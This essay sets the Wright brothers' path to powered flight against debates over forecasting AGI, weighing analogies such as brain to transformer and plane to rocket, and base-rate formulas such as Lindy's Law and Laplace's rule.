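Wind tunnel tests showed that Lilienthal's table was correct for his own wings, which were short with curved outlines. The Wrights had applied it to long rectangular wings, which also had a different curve from front to back, as the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company points out. The data did not hold for their design, and the table gave no indication that it might not apply to other designs.

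They doubted their instruments when the wind seemed to push harder on a square plate at 30° than at 45°, because everybody before them had measured the opposite. To check, they built a weather vane with two plates set 80° apart. If the result was right, the vane couldn't point steadily into the wind. Any small turn would put more force on the plate with the smaller angle and push the vane further round, until the plates stood at about 30° and 50°. When they tested the vane, it turned and settled at those angles.

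Anybody with a fan and some sheet metal could have repeated that experiment, and lift is still easy to check. A century after the original flights, Ash, Britcher and colleagues put a reproduction of the 1901 glider in a full-sized wind tunnel and measured its lift, drag and response to its controls.

### Learning to balance

A flying machine needs balance as well as lift. The air's push on a wing acts as if it were concentrated at one point, the centre of pressure, and a glider balances when that point coincides with its centre of gravity. Every gust moves the centre of pressure, so Lilienthal shifted his body to move the centre of gravity with it. The Wrights saw that this wouldn't work for large machines, because the disturbing forces grow with the wings and the wind while the pilot's weight stays the same.

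Other designers tried to make machines that righted themselves. Some hung the weight far below the wings, but it swung like a pendulum. (Kokotajlo's imaginary aircraft had the same fault.) Others set the wings in a shallow V, which worked in calm air but not in gusts. The Wrights abandoned automatic balance and had the pilot restore balance instead. The pilot twisted the wings, a method called wing warping, so that one end met the air at a larger angle and lifted more than the other. A movable surface in front controlled climbing and diving.

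The books the brothers had read also misled them about the centre of pressure, which was supposed to move forward as a wing tilts closer to level. The 1901 glider behaved so badly that they began to doubt this, and they flew one of its wings by itself as a kite. In a light wind the wing's front edge pulled upwards, but in a strong wind, when the wing flew at a smaller angle, the edge pulled down. On a deeply curved wing, the centre of pressure moves forward only up to a point and then moves back. After the brothers flattened the curve, the glider responded properly.

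The second surprise appeared only in free flight. When the pilot increased one wing's angle to raise it, that wing sometimes sank because the extra drag slowed it down. The Wrights had expected the opposite after testing the glider as a kite. A fixed fin at the back made the machine more dangerous. Wilbur Wright had concluded in 1901 that a glider could safely do without a tail, but the brothers solved the problem with a movable rear rudder that worked together with the wing warping.

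The Wright brothers had their wind-tunnel tables and most of their control system by autumn 1902, when they made nearly 1,000 glides, some against a 36-mile-an-hour wind.

### Power, and December 1903

When Chanute introduced Wright's 1901 lecture, he said that the lightest steam engine of fifteen years earlier had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1901, builders had reduced this to 10 pounds for steam engines and between 12½ and 15 for petrol engines. The Wrights built their own engine for 1903, planning for it to weigh no more than 200 pounds, and it gave 12 horsepower after a minute's running. At 200 pounds, that is about 17 pounds per horsepower, more than the best engines of two years before.

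These figures support part of Kokotajlo's argument, because nobody could have flown with the engines of 1886. But engines were light enough before anyone knew how to use them, and Maxim's machine had enough power to lift four tons. The last few years of delay came from poor control and unreliable data.

The Wright brothers hoped to borrow a theory of propellers from shipbuilders. They found that after a century of use, nobody properly understood how ships' propellers worked, and marine engineers relied on formulas fitted to experience. So the brothers treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral and argued about it for months, sometimes until each had adopted the other's position. Their first propellers, designed entirely by calculation, turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, which they estimated was about a third more than Maxim or Langley had achieved.

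On 14 December 1903 Wilbur Wright took off down a slope, climbed too steeply and came down after three and a half seconds. The brothers didn't count this as a flight, because the machine landed well below its starting point, so the attempt didn't prove that the engine could keep it up. Three days later they started from level ground. Orville flew for 12 seconds, and the fourth flight that day lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet against the wind. They claimed that this was the first time a machine carrying a person had raised itself by its own power, flown level without losing speed and landed undamaged.

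The Wright brothers didn't yet have a practical aircraft in 1904. Their airplane sometimes rolled over during a turn whatever the pilot did, and they didn't fix the problem until the end of September 1905. Most people learned of their success even later, because their first official public flights were in 1908, according to Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*.

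### Calculation and copying

People who argue about AI also disagree about how the Wright brothers arrived at a design that would fly. Some say the brothers calculated that their plane would fly, without reference to birds, and that it would have flown just as well if birds had never existed. They conclude that a machine's resemblance to a brain is no reason to expect it to think. Others say the Wrights copied their most important invention from birds and worked out the rest by trial, with little theory.

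There is evidence that the Wright brothers copied birds. Time reports that they watched buzzards and decided that the birds kept their balance by changing the angle of their wings. The idea for how to build this into a machine came from a cardboard inner-tube box, which Wilbur noticed he could twist from end to end without breaking it. Birds also influenced the wings, because the Wrights started from the table and curve of Lilienthal, who had based his work on bird flight.

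The Wrights learned from birds what needed controlling, but nobody could have found the size of the wings or the shape of the propellers by watching buzzards. To calculate how large to build the parts, the Wrights needed C, which they couldn't derive from theory and had to measure for each shape. They had also calculated that the 1901 glider would carry a man, and they were wrong. Their calculations deserved confidence in 1903 because they had checked the numbers in them.

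Watching buzzards gave the Wrights a useful mechanism before they had a theory of it, which lends some support to using the brain as a stand-in for general intelligence. But the Wrights knew which problem they wanted to solve, while other designers had watched birds and copied the flapping.

### Wilbur Wright's forecast

When Wilbur accepted a medal in Paris in November 1908, he said he had told Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years" (Great Aviation Quotes, *Predictions*). They were flying two years later, he said, and he had avoided predictions ever since. If he remembered correctly, he had overestimated by a factor of 25 how long it would take him and Orville to invent the first successful plane.

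In another version, told by the biographer Fred Kelly and quoted by O'Malley in *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors…*, Wilbur said on the way home from Kitty Hawk that people wouldn't fly in a thousand years. Both versions are recollections, and people tend to embellish stories about failed prophecies. Wilbur may only have been expressing a bad mood. The brothers got home on 22 August, and in his lecture on 18 September he told the engineers that a suitable engine was entirely practicable and that balance and steering were the only serious difficulties left.

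The optimists did no better. The Wrights recalled that for a time between 1885 and 1900, people had high hopes that the age of flying was at hand. Some of the forecasts from those years predicted flight too early, while the pessimists who followed predicted it too late. The history of flight therefore shows that experts can be badly wrong about their own field when they can't tell what a failure means, not that they are generally too pessimistic about it.

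Orville said much later that the 1901 failures had been encouraging in one way. The glider had produced a third of the expected lift, which would have suggested that flight was impossible if the published data had been right. But the data were wrong, so the result meant only that somebody had to make better measurements.

### Where AI is similar and where it isn't

AI researchers today also have many designs and little theory for choosing between them. But people have sometimes built machines that worked before understanding why they worked. The Montgolfier brothers flew hot-air balloons in 1783 while believing that smoke lifted them, and ships crossed oceans with propellers nobody understood. Developers have likewise made LLMs that program and prove theorems without a theory that explains why they can. These examples weaken an argument people sometimes made before LLMs, that trying to build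 an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence was like trying to build a flying machine while knowing only that birds fly.

The larger difference is that success was easier to recognise in early aviation than it is in AI. Anyone on the beach could see whether the machine had left the ground. The Wrights still needed a definition of flight that excluded hops and downhill glides, but few people would have disputed it. Two experts can watch the same AI system solve an open mathematical problem and disagree about whether it is a step towards general intelligence.

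AI is also more like a boat than a plane in that weak versions can still be useful. Wright pointed out that a boat that could go 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower would still go 4 miles an hour with one. A plane that could fly at 50 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower would need 500 to fly at 25, and couldn't stay up at any lower speed. He thought people had solved travel by land and water first because they could start with something small and useful and improve it, whereas a flying machine had to be very good before it was useful.

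Current AI already does many tasks, and companies can sell each improvement, so they can raise money and learn from use more easily than Maxim or Langley could. It also means that there may be no equivalent of the Wrights' first powered flight on 17 December 1903. If general intelligence is a matter of degree, AI could keep improving gradually, as boats did. If it is all-or-nothing, a system could be commercially successful for years without ever becoming generally intelligent, much as a fast car might impress people who had never seen a plane.

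### The search for AI's counterpart to lift

In an online discussion from about 2011, one commenter proposed that AI already had its counterpart to lift in "induction power", the ability to infer patterns from data. Another replied that the ancient Chinese had paper planes without a theory of flight, while AI researchers had a theory but no "paper brain". The situation has since reversed. LLMs are at least a paper brain, but researchers still don't agree on what to measure.

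The closest thing to induction power that developers routinely measure is training loss, a model's average error in predicting text:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pₜ

N is the number of tokens, and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and at one quarter the loss is 1.39. Like lift, the loss is a single number that researchers can measure on small models, and scaling laws let them estimate it for larger ones.

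The Wrights knew that their machine would stay up once its lift equalled its weight, but nobody knows what loss a language model would need to be general, or whether such a value exists. The loss also depends on how the tokenizer divides the text and on the text itself, because railway timetables and poetry aren't equally predictable.

Average loss can also hide a large improvement in reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand can be predicted only by careful reasoning, and a model raises the probability it gives to these tokens from 1% to 90%. Its loss on them falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045. A slight improvement in predicting punctuation could lower another model's average loss by the same amount.

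The loss on ordinary text also doesn't measure the effects of later training. Developers produced reasoning models by training them to answer checkable problems correctly, and a model can improve greatly at mathematics without getting better at predicting web pages. And a loss measured with fixed weights can't show whether the system would learn a new job and remember it.

Other candidate measures don't correspond to lift. Training computation is more like engine power, which Maxim had in abundance. A benchmark score is like the distance one machine glided from one hill, which isn't enough to work out how to design the next machine. Chollet's measure, how efficiently a system learns new skills, is closer to what people mean by intelligence. To use it as the Wrights used lift, researchers would have to agree on the range of skills and on what counts as experience.

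The best thing to measure might be the share of improvement that comes from transfer, which researchers can find by leaving a family of tasks out of training. They could measure it on small models, as the Wrights tested small wings in a wind tunnel. But the Wrights could apply their results to full-size wings because they knew how lift grows with area and speed. As boys, they had built bigger and bigger copies of a toy helicopter and were astonished that the larger ones flew worse, because they didn't know that a machine twice as long needs eight times the power. Nobody yet has the corresponding rule for transfer, so a design that generalises poorly in a small model might generalise well in a large one, or the other way round.

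## What analogies can support in a forecast

The Wrights reasoned by analogy when they designed full-size wings from tests of small ones. Forecasters who use the brain or the history of flight to estimate how soon AGI will arrive also reason by analogy, but they usually lack a rule that connects the two cases.

### When a likeness supports a conclusion

In an argument from analogy, we note that two things are alike in some ways and infer that a further feature of one also belongs to the other. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the Sun and turn on their axes as Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they had inhabitants too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), later logicians disagreed about this argument. Stebbing found it fairly plausible because its conclusion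 was so modest, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

Mill thought that if two things we know well share nine of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they share the next one. But there is no agreed way to count properties, and whoever lists them usually has a side in the argument. Some likenesses are also irrelevant. For example, "is the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "is the same length as" does among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that lines of the same length do.

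The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a better test in 1966. She set out an analogy as a table with a column for each of the two things being compared. The table below uses her layout for the brain and the transformer.

| | Human brain | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | Many units whose connections change with experience | Many units whose weights change in training |
| Known likeness | A shared workspace, according to one theory | A similar structure in one Claude model |
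| Known difference | Learns while in use | Weights normally fixed after training |
| Known difference | Signals go round in loops | Has to write out its steps |
| Inferred likeness | General intelligence | General intelligence? |

Each row compares the brain with the transformer. A separate question is whether the features in the upper rows of the brain's column cause the one at the bottom. Hesse required such a causal connection, and she rejected an analogy if the known differences included anything essential to that connection.

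Paul Bartha loosened both conditions in 2010. In his version, the connection in the known case can be a cause, a proof or a strong correlation, and which differences matter depends on the conclusion. Benjamin Franklin's argument about lightning would fail Hesse's test but pass Bartha's. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he expected it to attract lightning too. He didn't know of a cause linking the twelve properties to this thirteenth one, and he asked for an experiment.

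An argument from analogy can be weaker when the two cases are more alike. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold makes life harder.

Adding a feature of the brain to a transformer would make the two look more alike in the table, but it would help the argument only if that feature contributes to generality. Nobody knows which of the brain's features do. If general intelligence requires learning during use, the analogy with today's models fails because of the first difference in the table, but that difference hardly matters if a workspace and enough training are sufficient.

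An analogy with such a gap can still show that an idea deserves investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from showing that an idea is probable, and says it is hard to translate one into the other. The brain is a good reason to take seriously the idea that a large trained network could be general, but it is much less useful for judging whether the chance is 20% or 80%.

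Using an analogy to raise a probability also poses a technical problem. In Bayesian reasoning, a forecaster changes an estimate when new evidence arrives. People have known since the 1950s that artificial networks resemble the brain in some ways, so a careful forecaster's estimate should already reflect this and shouldn't change when the comparison is repeated. One solution is to let analogies help set the starting estimate. The comparison with the brain might justify starting at 10% instead of one in a million, and test results would then move the estimate up or down.

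The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each analogy depends on particular facts. When Galileo saw points of light on the dark side of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, he inferred that the Moon had mountains, because mountaintops on Earth catch the light first too. The inference worked because light and shadow behave the same way in both places. Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that no universal logic of analogy exists.

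### Two trips to the Moon

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, compares current AI with aircraft and human-level intelligence with the Moon. AI research from 1956 onwards produced the equivalent of balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning then supplied an engine light enough for powered flight. He expects this technology to change the world as much as aviation did. But however much people improve a plane, it won't reach the Moon, because that takes a rocket, which works on different principles.

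A plane can't reach the Moon because its wings and engines need air, and space has none. That connection is clear, so the analogy meets Bartha's first condition. But Brooks doesn't say what corresponds to air in AI, meaning something that current systems depend on and that runs out before human-level intelligence. Without that counterpart, the comparison expresses his belief vividly but doesn't add much support. He openly says that he held the beliefs first and then found an analogy to fit them.

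Brooks's forecast also doesn't follow from the analogy. He is uneasy about predictions of human-level AI even within seven decades, but people landed on the Moon 66 years after the Wrights' first powered flight. Writing in 2020, he dated deep learning's breakthrough to about ten years earlier, so the same interval would put human-level AI around 2076, less than six decades after he wrote. He could reply that the distances needn't match, and he does say that nobody knows how deep AI's "gravity well" is, but that means it could also be shallow.

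Another difference, which a reader of the essay pointed out, is that there is almost nothing useful between Earth and the Moon, whereas there are many useful systems between current AI and human-level intelligence, and each may teach researchers something about minds. The reader suggested comparing AI with the synthesis of organic molecules. People once believed that these molecules required a vital force, but chemists gradually learned to make more complicated ones.

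Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, uses the Moon for a more modest purpose in *Ways to think about AGI*, an essay from May 2024. He observes that the engineers of the Apollo programme had a theory of gravity and a theory of rockets. Isaac Newton could have checked their sums, at least in principle. The central one is the rocket equation:

v = u ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here v is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with fuel and m₁ is its mass without it. Escaping Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. If the exhaust leaves at 4 kilometres per second, the rocket has to start at about 16 times its final mass, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. On a planet of the same density but twice the diameter, the escape speed doubles and the mass ratio rises to about 270. This is why Brooks could say that chemical rockets might not be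 enough on a larger Earth.

AI has no such equation and no agreed counterpart to lift. Evans writes that we can see the rocket going up but don't know how far away the Moon is. He uses the comparison to identify something AI researchers lack, not to predict a date, which makes it easier to defend than Brooks's version.

The missing theory is a reason to hold a wide range of estimates, not to conclude that AGI is far away. The Montgolfiers flew without understanding why, and Evans himself answers "Maybe, yes!" to the question of whether LLMs will reach AGI. He also admits that his analogy leaves out some people's main worry, because a failed Apollo mission couldn't have ended humanity.

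### Planes and the jobs of birds

A satire from the early 2020s makes fun of people who dismiss AI by listing what it can't do. Its narrator, unimpressed by planes, says that birds are the only "general flight" machines. After more than a century, he says, no plane has caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff like an eagle, or pushed a rival's eggs out of a nest like a cuckoo chick. He concludes that jobs such as hunting and carrying messages or cargo are safe for birds, and that birds can always retrain to supervise the planes.

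The joke works because readers know what planes are for, and that aviation can succeed without doing everything a bird does. One reader of the satire added that engineers could probably build a drone that dragged a goat off a cliff and burned it for fuel, but nobody has any reason to. So if a machine has never done a task, the reason may be that the task is hard or that nobody wants it done.

The same ambiguity affects lists of what AI can't do. Suppose one forecaster uses "AGI" to mean a system that can replace most office workers, and another uses it to mean a system that learns any skill from as few examples as a person needs. They could agree about every fact and still predict AGI decades apart. The first might consider poor sample efficiency as irrelevant as a plane's inability to throw goats, while the second would consider it as serious as an inability to land.

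The satire can't show which forecaster is right. A critic of LLMs who names learning on the job has chosen an ability that employers want and developers are trying to provide, unlike throwing goats. To use the comparison fairly, a forecaster would first have to say what the system must do, then ask whether doing it requires the missing ability.

### Seven, 41 or 73 years

Historical comparisons look more precise when they come with dates. In October 2025 Byrnes had a long online exchange with a writer who gave AGI by 2032 less than a 0.1% chance. Neither thought LLMs would become AGI, but they disagreed about how quickly a replacement could mature. The writer had called it "extremely unlikely" that a new approach would go from conception to AGI within seven years.

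Byrnes suggested that somebody in 2018 would probably have found it absurd that LLMs, then known from one or two papers, could attract hundreds of billions of dollars and solve Olympiad problems by 2025. He thought a new approach could develop even faster, because researchers now have far more computing power and better software.

The writer answered with other intervals.

| Start | End | Years |
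|---|---|---|
| First GPT model, 2018 | LLMs of 2025 | 7 |
| Backpropagation, 1970 | AlexNet, an image-recognition network, which the writer dated to 2011 | 41 |
| First proposals for artificial neural networks, 1943 | AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, 2016 | 73 |

The three intervals come from the same line of research but measure different things, and nobody has one that ends with AGI. The first runs from a working model to systems that neither of them considered AGI. The second runs from a learning method to its first great public success, and the third from an idea about neurons to a program that plays one game.

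The writer also pointed out that the seven-year figure is too short even for people who think LLMs are the right path. Those who expected AGI in another two to seven years were implicitly allowing 9 to 14 years from the first GPT model. Similarly, LeCun had said that his own research plan would take at least a decade from 2024.

Byrnes then questioned when to start counting. The approach that eventually works might already be ten years old and still obscure because it doesn't yet do anything impressive. He guessed that once it became impressive enough for most people to notice, it would need only zero to two more years to mature. A forecaster could therefore say that the same approach takes decades or months, depending on the starting point.

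Forecasting by analogy requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases from which the forecast takes its base rate, and loose terms make that choice harder. *"AI" == "vehicle"?* quotes Brooks on a comparison by Narayanan and Kapoor, who imagine a language with one noun for bicycles, nuclear submarines and rockets. Almost any claim about "vehicles" in that language would be true of only a few of them. "Paradigm" is as loose in this exchange, where it covers both a mathematical idea from 1943 and a product with hundreds of millions of users.

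The writer eventually conceded that nobody could know which comparison was most apt. That is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with a chance below 0.1%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the right approach already exists, and a 5% chance that such an approach would mature in seven years. The product is 0.5%, five times the writer's upper limit. To stay below 0.1%, a forecaster has to be very confident about at least one of these numbers, and three conflicting intervals don't justify that confidence. Byrnes said he would hardly have objected to a figure below 20%. He also cited Wilbur Wright's forecast of 50 years as a warning that even people doing the work can be far too pessimistic.

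### A rule for waiting

Alexander uses a formula he calls Lindy's Law instead of searching for a matching case. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends it when all we know about a process is how long it has lasted.

Imagine a gap between two advances, and suppose we find ourselves at a random point in it. Let f be the fraction of the gap that has already passed, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If T years have gone by since the last advance, the whole gap lasts T/f years. The next advance arrives within t years if T/f is no more than T + t, or in other words if f is at least T/(T + t). The chance of that is

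P = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

Alexander illustrates the idea with geysers. If a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, the formula gives it about a one in 880 million chance of erupting in the next hour. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, the chance is 60/70, or about 86%.

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so T = 9. The chance of another advance as important is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine years, so the median wait is nine years. There is a 10% chance that the wait will exceed 81 years, and the average wait is infinite because very long waits raise it without limit. If AGI needs an advance as large as deep learning, which Astral Codex Ten dates to 2010, T is 16 and there is a 25% chance of such an advance within a little over five years.

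Alexander concludes that people who expect a new approach to be necessary shouldn't feel sure that AGI is far off. This follows if one accepts the formula, but the percentages depend heavily on which past advance one considers comparable. The table applies the formula to the dates on his list.

| Last comparable advance | Years since, in 2026 | Chance of another within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 71% |
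| Training on human ratings, 2022 | 4 | 56% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 36% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 24% |
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 8% |

Choosing a row means judging how much is missing from current AI, which Byrnes, Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagree about. The formula converts that judgement into a percentage but provides no basis for making it.

The formula also requires the forecaster to ask at a random moment in the gap between breakthroughs. A month after a breakthrough, it gives a 92% chance of another within a year, which is hard to believe. Many people began asking about AGI because transformers had succeeded. If such questions tend to follow breakthroughs, they come early in the gap, and the formula will make the next advance seem closer than it is.

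History provides only a weak check on the formula. In 1976, nine years after the first networks with several layers, it would have given a 36% chance that the next advance on Alexander's list would come within five years. The advance took 34 years. The formula gave a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so this one case doesn't refute it. Someone using the formula in 1901, with the balloons of 1783 as the last comparable advance, would have given powered flight a 1.7% chance by 1903. Someone who knew how light engines had become could have made a better forecast.

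Alexander agrees that it is better to forecast from knowledge of the process where that knowledge exists. An epidemiologist, for example, forecasts an epidemic from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it, without asking how long it has lasted. Alexander also thinks the growing number of AI researchers will more than make up for the easiest discoveries having already been made, so he considers the formula's waiting times too long, if anything. That could be right, but it is a claim about how research works and needs its own evidence.

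An older formula, Laplace's rule of succession, handles the same problem by counting trials. After N trials without a success, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(N + 2). Nine years without a new advance could count as one nine-year trial, nine yearly trials or 108 monthly trials, which makes the chance of an advance in the next nine years 33%, 47% or 49.8%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) suggests a correction for applying the rule to events over time. With no new advance since the starting date, the corrected rule gives 50%, the same as Alexander's formula.

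*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* warns that Laplace's rule usually overestimates the chance of something that has never happened, because it gives the event a 50% chance on the first trial. It recommends choosing a lower starting chance based on similar past cases or common sense. New approaches to AI have appeared before, but AGI hasn't, so the warning applies most strongly to forecasts that the next advance will lead directly to AGI.

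### What the stand-in is worth in percentage points

A forecaster can combine these pieces in one calculation. The numbers here are illustrative and aren't anyone's estimate. Let p be the chance that transformers are sufficient for AGI, perhaps with further training and added parts. If they are, suppose there is a 70% chance of AGI within five years. If they aren't, use the 36% from the waiting-time formula with T = 9. The forecast is then

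P(AGI within five years) = 0.70p + 0.36(1 − p)

A forecaster who thinks the transformer is probably a different kind of tool from the brain might set p at 0.3 and get a forecast of 46%. One who thinks they are the same kind of tool might set p at 0.8 and get 63%. The two disagree sharply about the transformer, but their forecasts differ by only 17 percentage points.

The gap is small because 36% is a generous estimate. It is the chance that another advance as important as the transformer arrives within five years, and the calculation assumes that this advance would produce AGI immediately. ChatGPT came about five years after the transformer. Alexander argues that most of that time was spent building larger models, and that a company could now give a new design enormous computing power almost at once. Even so, the new design might need a couple of years of work, or it might solve only part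 of the problem.

| If transformers aren't sufficient | Chance of AGI within five years in that case | Forecast with p = 0.3 | Forecast with p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next advance is enough at once | 36% | 46% | 63% |
| The next advance is enough but takes two years to develop | 25% | 39% | 61% |
| It takes two years and has only a 50% chance of being enough | 12.5% | 30% | 59% |

The two forecasters are 29 points apart in the last row. Whether the transformer can stand in for general intelligence therefore matters much more to people who expect a replacement to be slow or incomplete than to people who share Alexander's optimism about the next approach.

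The calculation also assumes that the search for a new approach would continue at the same pace whatever happens to LLMs. Alexander himself expects companies to avoid the risk of new designs while larger LLMs keep improving, and to try existing alternatives within months if progress stops. If LLMs keep getting more useful for five years without becoming general, companies could put off replacing them, and even the 12.5% might be too high.
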